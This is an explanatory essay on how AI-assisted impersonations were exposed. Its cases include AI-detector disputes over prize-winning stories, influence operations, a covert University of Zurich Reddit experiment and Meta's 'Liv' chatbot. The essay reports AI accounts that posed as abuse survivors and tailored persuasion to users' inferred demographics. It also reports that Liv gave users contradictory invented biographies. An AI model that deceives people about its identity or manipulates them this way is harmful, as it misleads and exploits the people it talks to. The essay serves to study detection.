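In May 2026, readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. They shared detector results and pointed to stylistic features that reminded them of AI writing, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), which reproduces a report from Bangladesh's *Daily Star*. The critic ML Kejera writes in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) that the AI detector Pangram was run on every winning story since 2012 and flagged this one and two by other writers as involving at least some AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and later ended its partnership with the prize.

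The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped files. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to create their stories, and named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries.

Kejera objects that detectors are biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. The objection links to a Stanford article on the 2023 findings, which concerned Chinese exam candidates and older detectors. Those findings are weak evidence about how Pangram treats Caribbean fiction in 2026, and none of the audits above tested that. The reports also don't show that Trinidadian English triggered the accusation. The Foundation's evidence was drafts and timestamps, which record how a story developed, whereas a detector has to infer this from the finished text.

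A similar dispute followed in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had classified all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI, and some people on social media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. After interviewing Kundizeza and analysing metadata from the drafts, the organisers let the award stand. They will now require declarations about AI use from publishers who submit stories and from every shortlisted writer.

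## Impersonations found in use and what exposed them

Like the prize organisers, people who exposed real impersonations have relied mostly on evidence other than wording, although odd wording sometimes first made them suspicious.

### Influence operations

Before language models, impersonating many members of a community took a large staff. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid people to pose as Americans on social media around the 2016 US election. Its Facebook page Blacktivist, presented as the work of Black activists, got more than 300,000 likes. The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that the agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Digital blackface* uses the term to describe non-Black people who use the images or language of Black technoculture to deceive, manipulate or exploit.

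Facebook announced in September 2017 that a review of political advertising purchases had led it to about 470 connected accounts and pages, probably operating from Russia. Some Black readers may have noticed wrong phrases on these pages much earlier, but a page can keep growing even as it loses sceptical readers. The agency's staff could also avoid wrong phrases by reposting what genuine activists had written.

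AI companies can see the requests that produced a text, which readers and social media platforms cannot. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes High Five, the company's name for an operation in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write short political comments in English and Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English. OpenAI linked the operation to a marketing company in the country. Local staff can tell whether a comment in Taglish sounds right, so the language would probably not have exposed these accounts.

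Anthropic and Google also publish reports on the misuse of their models, but no company can monitor a model that somebody has downloaded. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) that such models suit covert operations for this reason. Threat reports therefore miss some of the most careful impostors, including those who fine-tune their own models.

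Olejnik also tested whether small models can keep up a political persona. Four models replied to 180 Reddit discussions as eight characters, including an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one. The characters remained so stable across the 11,520 replies that Olejnik suggests treating excessive consistency as a sign of automation. But the experiment had no human commenters for comparison, and people with strong opinions can be very consistent too. A version of one of the four models also did all the grading.

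### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The discussions came from r/changemyview, a forum where people invite arguments against their own views. Researchers from the University of Zurich had used the same forum for a secret experiment on persuasion. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The forum's moderators described the experiment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI accounts posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, a rape victim and a counsellor for abuse survivors, among others. The experimenters used a separate model to guess each target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the comments could appeal to that person.

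One comment, by a supposed survivor, contained the aside "(willing to call it)" before the words *statutory rape*, which sounds like someone choosing words carefully over a painful memory. Readers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments took this sort of personal tone as a sign of a human writer. Dialect would have been little help with the other personas, since a Black man on a debating forum may well write in standard English. The researchers also read every comment to check for harmful content before posting it, and they could have removed an obvious machine phrase at the same time.

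The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. By then, Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which hid their posts from other users, according to a copy of 404 Media's report on the site Administrata. This is consistent with the moderators' list of 13 accounts that were still active. Spam filters usually respond to an account's behaviour, such as how often it posts, so the bans don't show that the software recognised machine-written text or a false identity.

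The case also does not show that every user believed the 13 remaining accounts. Users with suspicions had a reason to keep quiet, because the forum's rules barred people from discussing fake AI accounts in the comments until the moderators relaxed them. The university told 404 Media that the results will not be published, so nobody outside the research team can check how often the people who replied suspected a machine.

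### Meta's "Liv"

The chatbot Liv, one of 28 AI characters Meta created in 2023, had an Instagram profile that described it as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*, quoting *Rolling Stone*, notes that the profile also said Liv was an "AI managed by Meta". Users therefore didn't have to work out whether a machine was writing, but they could still judge whether the character sounded like the woman it portrayed.

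Karen Attiah, a Black columnist, published her conversation with Liv, Meta's Black AI character, in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). Liv's greeting ended with "spill the tea", slang for sharing gossip. Attiah immediately found this inauthentic because the two of them had only just met and there was no gossip to share. Liv defined the phrase correctly when asked, but had used it in the wrong situation, a mistake that a count of slang words would miss.

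Attiah then asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage. Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's famous fried chicken and collard greens. In an interview for NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah compared the answers to a Hallmark card. They also fit poorly with Liv's earlier statement that its mother was white, with Irish and Polish ancestry, though they didn't strictly contradict it.

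Liv's story proved inconsistent when users compared what it had told them. It had told the journalist Parker Molloy that it grew up in an Italian American family and had picked up AAE from its "wife and her squad", but it told other users that it was Ethiopian and Italian. Each biography is plausible, but they can't both be true of the same person. An investigator would need several conversations to notice such contradictions, or the suspicious lack of variation in Olejnik's personas.

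Attiah's conversation with Liv is not a fair test of how well an insider can spot an impostor, because the profile had already announced that Liv was an AI and its description made Attiah expect exaggerated "sass". Liv also claimed that its creators included no Black people and that it guessed users' backgrounds from their language. Attiah did not treat these claims as facts, and a chatbot can easily invent such details. Meta deleted the profiles while Attiah was still chatting with Liv. The company attributed the deletion to a bug that prevented people from blocking the profiles (Fortune, 2025).

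### Videos of supposed food-aid recipients

In autumn 2025, a US government shutdown threatened payments under SNAP, the food-aid programme often called food stamps. AI-generated videos of supposed recipients drew millions of views. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* reports that most showed Black women boasting about benefits, arguing with shop staff or stealing.

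The best-documented clip lasts 15 seconds and shows a woman in Atlanta telling a reporter that she sells her food stamps for cash. The fact-checker Alan Duke transcribed it in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP Food Stamps* (2025). The woman says "I'm gonna keep it real with you" and "Folks say we're taking advantage", but uses none of the seven AAE features that Dunlap and McCoy counted. Their absence proves nothing, because she speaks only five sentences.

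Another video did contain AAE grammar. The speaker complained of "seven different baby daddies and none of 'em no good for me", which combines negative concord with a missing *are*. Fox News quoted the line in an article that presented the videos as real, according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints*. In Dunlap and McCoy's interviews, negative concord was strong evidence of a human speaker when the alternative was GPT-4o-mini. That result would make the video seem more likely to be real, but it may not apply here, because the person who made the video could have written the line and had the software speak it.

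Speech can be grammatical and still sound unconvincing. WIRED's *The Viral 'DoorDash Girl' Saga Unearthed a Nightmare for Black Creators* describes the speech in clips from one TikTok account as "butchered" AAE or "blaccent", an imitation of a Black accent. Viewers who know the dialect may therefore have heard errors that a transcript wouldn't show.

Duke determined that the Atlanta video was AI-generated without analysing the woman's speech. The TikTok channel that first posted the clip had labelled it as AI-generated, although copies elsewhere had lost the label. The video was not on the website of the television station whose microphone the reporter held, and a veteran of the station didn't recognise the reporter. KFF, discussing the videos in general, mentions sound that didn't match the picture. Online commenters pointed out that Fox's examples were AI-generated, and Fox rewrote its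 article.

Many other viewers missed these signs. More than 3,000 people commented on the TikTok video about selling food stamps, and nearly two thirds reacted as though it were real, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). The Times used AI tools to help classify the comments, and some of the accounts may have been fake. The remaining third had not necessarily recognized the video as fake, since a comment may not address whether it is real.

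Even an expert in the dialect cannot expose a fake video from its wording if the words came from a real person. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken* (2025) describes a realistic speaker, apparently made with AI, who repeated word for word what another TikTok user had said a few days earlier. The copy drew more than 200,000 views. The evidence that it was fake lay in the artificial face and voice, and in the earlier video.

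### Messages from Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio

The clearest language clue in these cases comes from the impersonation of one person, Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. In spring 2025, somebody posing as her texted senators, governors and business executives, and phoned some of them. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Mediaite's *Someone Is Reportedly Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff in Texts*, recipients said that many of the messages had broken grammar and were more formal than Wiles usually is.

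Hasty typing could explain the texts' broken grammar, and caution about a sensitive subject could explain their formality, but neither is likely to explain both. The recipients also knew how Wiles normally wrote to them. Their observation suggests that somebody else wrote the texts, but not that a machine did. The suspicion of AI in the case concerned the voice on the calls, which some people thought sounded like hers.

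Even in this case, recipients had stronger evidence than style. Some lawmakers became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer, and one did when the impostor requested a cash transfer. The messages and calls also didn't come from her number. It is unclear from the newspaper's account who noticed the style before learning the messages were fake and who noticed it only afterwards, when odd phrases are much easier to see.

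In mid-June 2025, someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, targeted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The account's display name looked like a State Department email address, but the address didn't work, according to an NBC report cited by ASIS International, a security industry association.

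An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated", as Lee (2025) reports in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. The official could have meant the voice, the wording, the fake address or the whole plan, and the department declined to give details for security reasons. Rubio was more open about earlier incidents, as Psaledakis reports in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*. Within days of his taking office in January, foreign ministers were calling the State Department to ask whether he had just texted them. The ministers had some reason to doubt the texts, but they had to call to find out whether he had sent them.

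The new British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged a few texts with another person impersonating Wiles in 2026. Burnham soon grew suspicious and reported the exchange to the security authorities, a government official said in The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). The official would not describe the messages. Burnham may have noticed a phrase Wiles would not use, or found it odd that she was texting him.

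### A cloned accent at Ferrari

In a 2024 fraud attempt, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages and then a call, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Bloomberg, the voice convincingly reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* also credits the executive's question with stopping the attack.

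Ferrari's executive already had doubts, partly because small details in the voice sounded mechanical. But a bad connection can make a genuine caller sound mechanical too, and a better clone might not have such flaws. The question tested knowledge, which a more accurate accent could not supply. An impostor who had read the two men's messages might have known the answer, so it is safer to ask about a shared memory that nobody has written down.

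### What official advice recommends

FBI (2024) guidance on calls from supposed relatives told people to "listen closely to the tone and word choice". The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) repeats this advice and explains that real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical". An FBI warning from July 2026 repeats both points.

If a cloned voice is nearly identical to the real one, tone won't do much to expose it. Word choice is more promising because the impostor, or a chatbot working for the impostor, still has to choose words that the real person would use. Acquaintances can sometimes detect an impostor by word choice, as Wiles's contacts did, but the friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' chat experiment mostly could not.

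The first message may also be too short to contain any personal habit to check, because impostors typically ask to move to an encrypted app almost immediately. In the FBI's example of an opening message, the request consists of "let's schedule a Signal call" and a number. The victim has more language to judge as the conversation continues, but the impostor also has more time to win their trust.

Canadian advice concentrates instead on whether the speaker is a machine. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) recommends listening for a flat tone, choppy sentences and unexpected background noise. These are faults in speech software that developers have good reason to fix. Some people also speak flatly or in short sentences, particularly when they are ill, frightened or using a second language.

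Both agencies also recommend checks that don't depend on language. The FBI tells people to look up the supposed sender's number independently and call it, and suggests that families agree on a secret word. In the message to Sam, "aunt Deb" says her old phone is broken, which would explain an unanswered call, and discourages him from asking his mother. Those two details are better reasons for suspicion than the semicolon. If no one answers the old number, Sam can still call his mother.

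### How often language exposed the impostor

The table sorts these cases by what settled the matter. It leaves out the copied TikTok video, in which the words were genuine.

| What settled it | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disclosure or a label from whoever ran the account | the last 13 Zurich accounts; Liv; the Atlanta video |
| Account activity or infrastructure | Internet Research Agency; High Five |
| Gaps in the impostor's knowledge | Wiles in 2025; Ferrari |
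| A call to the supposed sender's office | earlier texts in Rubio's name |
| Wording alone | none |
| Not public | Rubio in June 2025; Burnham's texts |

Wording helped raise suspicion in at least two of the ten cases, Liv and the first Wiles impersonation. Some of the classifications are debatable, because the Wiles case involved several cues at once and Reddit's filters had removed most of the Zurich accounts before the researchers came forward.

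Like the murder cases with forged messages, these ten cases were all discovered and publicised, so the table can't show how often language exposes impostors. Suppose that out of 1,000 impersonations, odd wording exposes 100, phone calls expose another 100, and 800 succeed unnoticed. If what exposed the impostor becomes public in 20% of the wording cases and 60% of the phone call cases, readers of the news would learn of 20 and 60 cases. They would conclude that wording accounts for a quarter of exposures, when it accounts for half, and they couldn't tell that it caught only a tenth of all the impersonations.

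Investigators have a good reason to keep a language cue secret, because an impostor who learns that the messages were too formal can correct that in the next batch. Officials can openly recommend checking by phone, which works even when impostors know about it. Official accounts may therefore underreport language cues, while the press may overreport them because a phrase like "spill the tea" makes a better story than a spam filter.

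An impersonation may also go unrecorded. If Sam deletes his aunt's text because it sounds wrong, the wording has exposed the impersonation, but he has no reason to tell anyone. If he sends the $300 and Deb never mentions it, nobody records that the wording failed to alert him.
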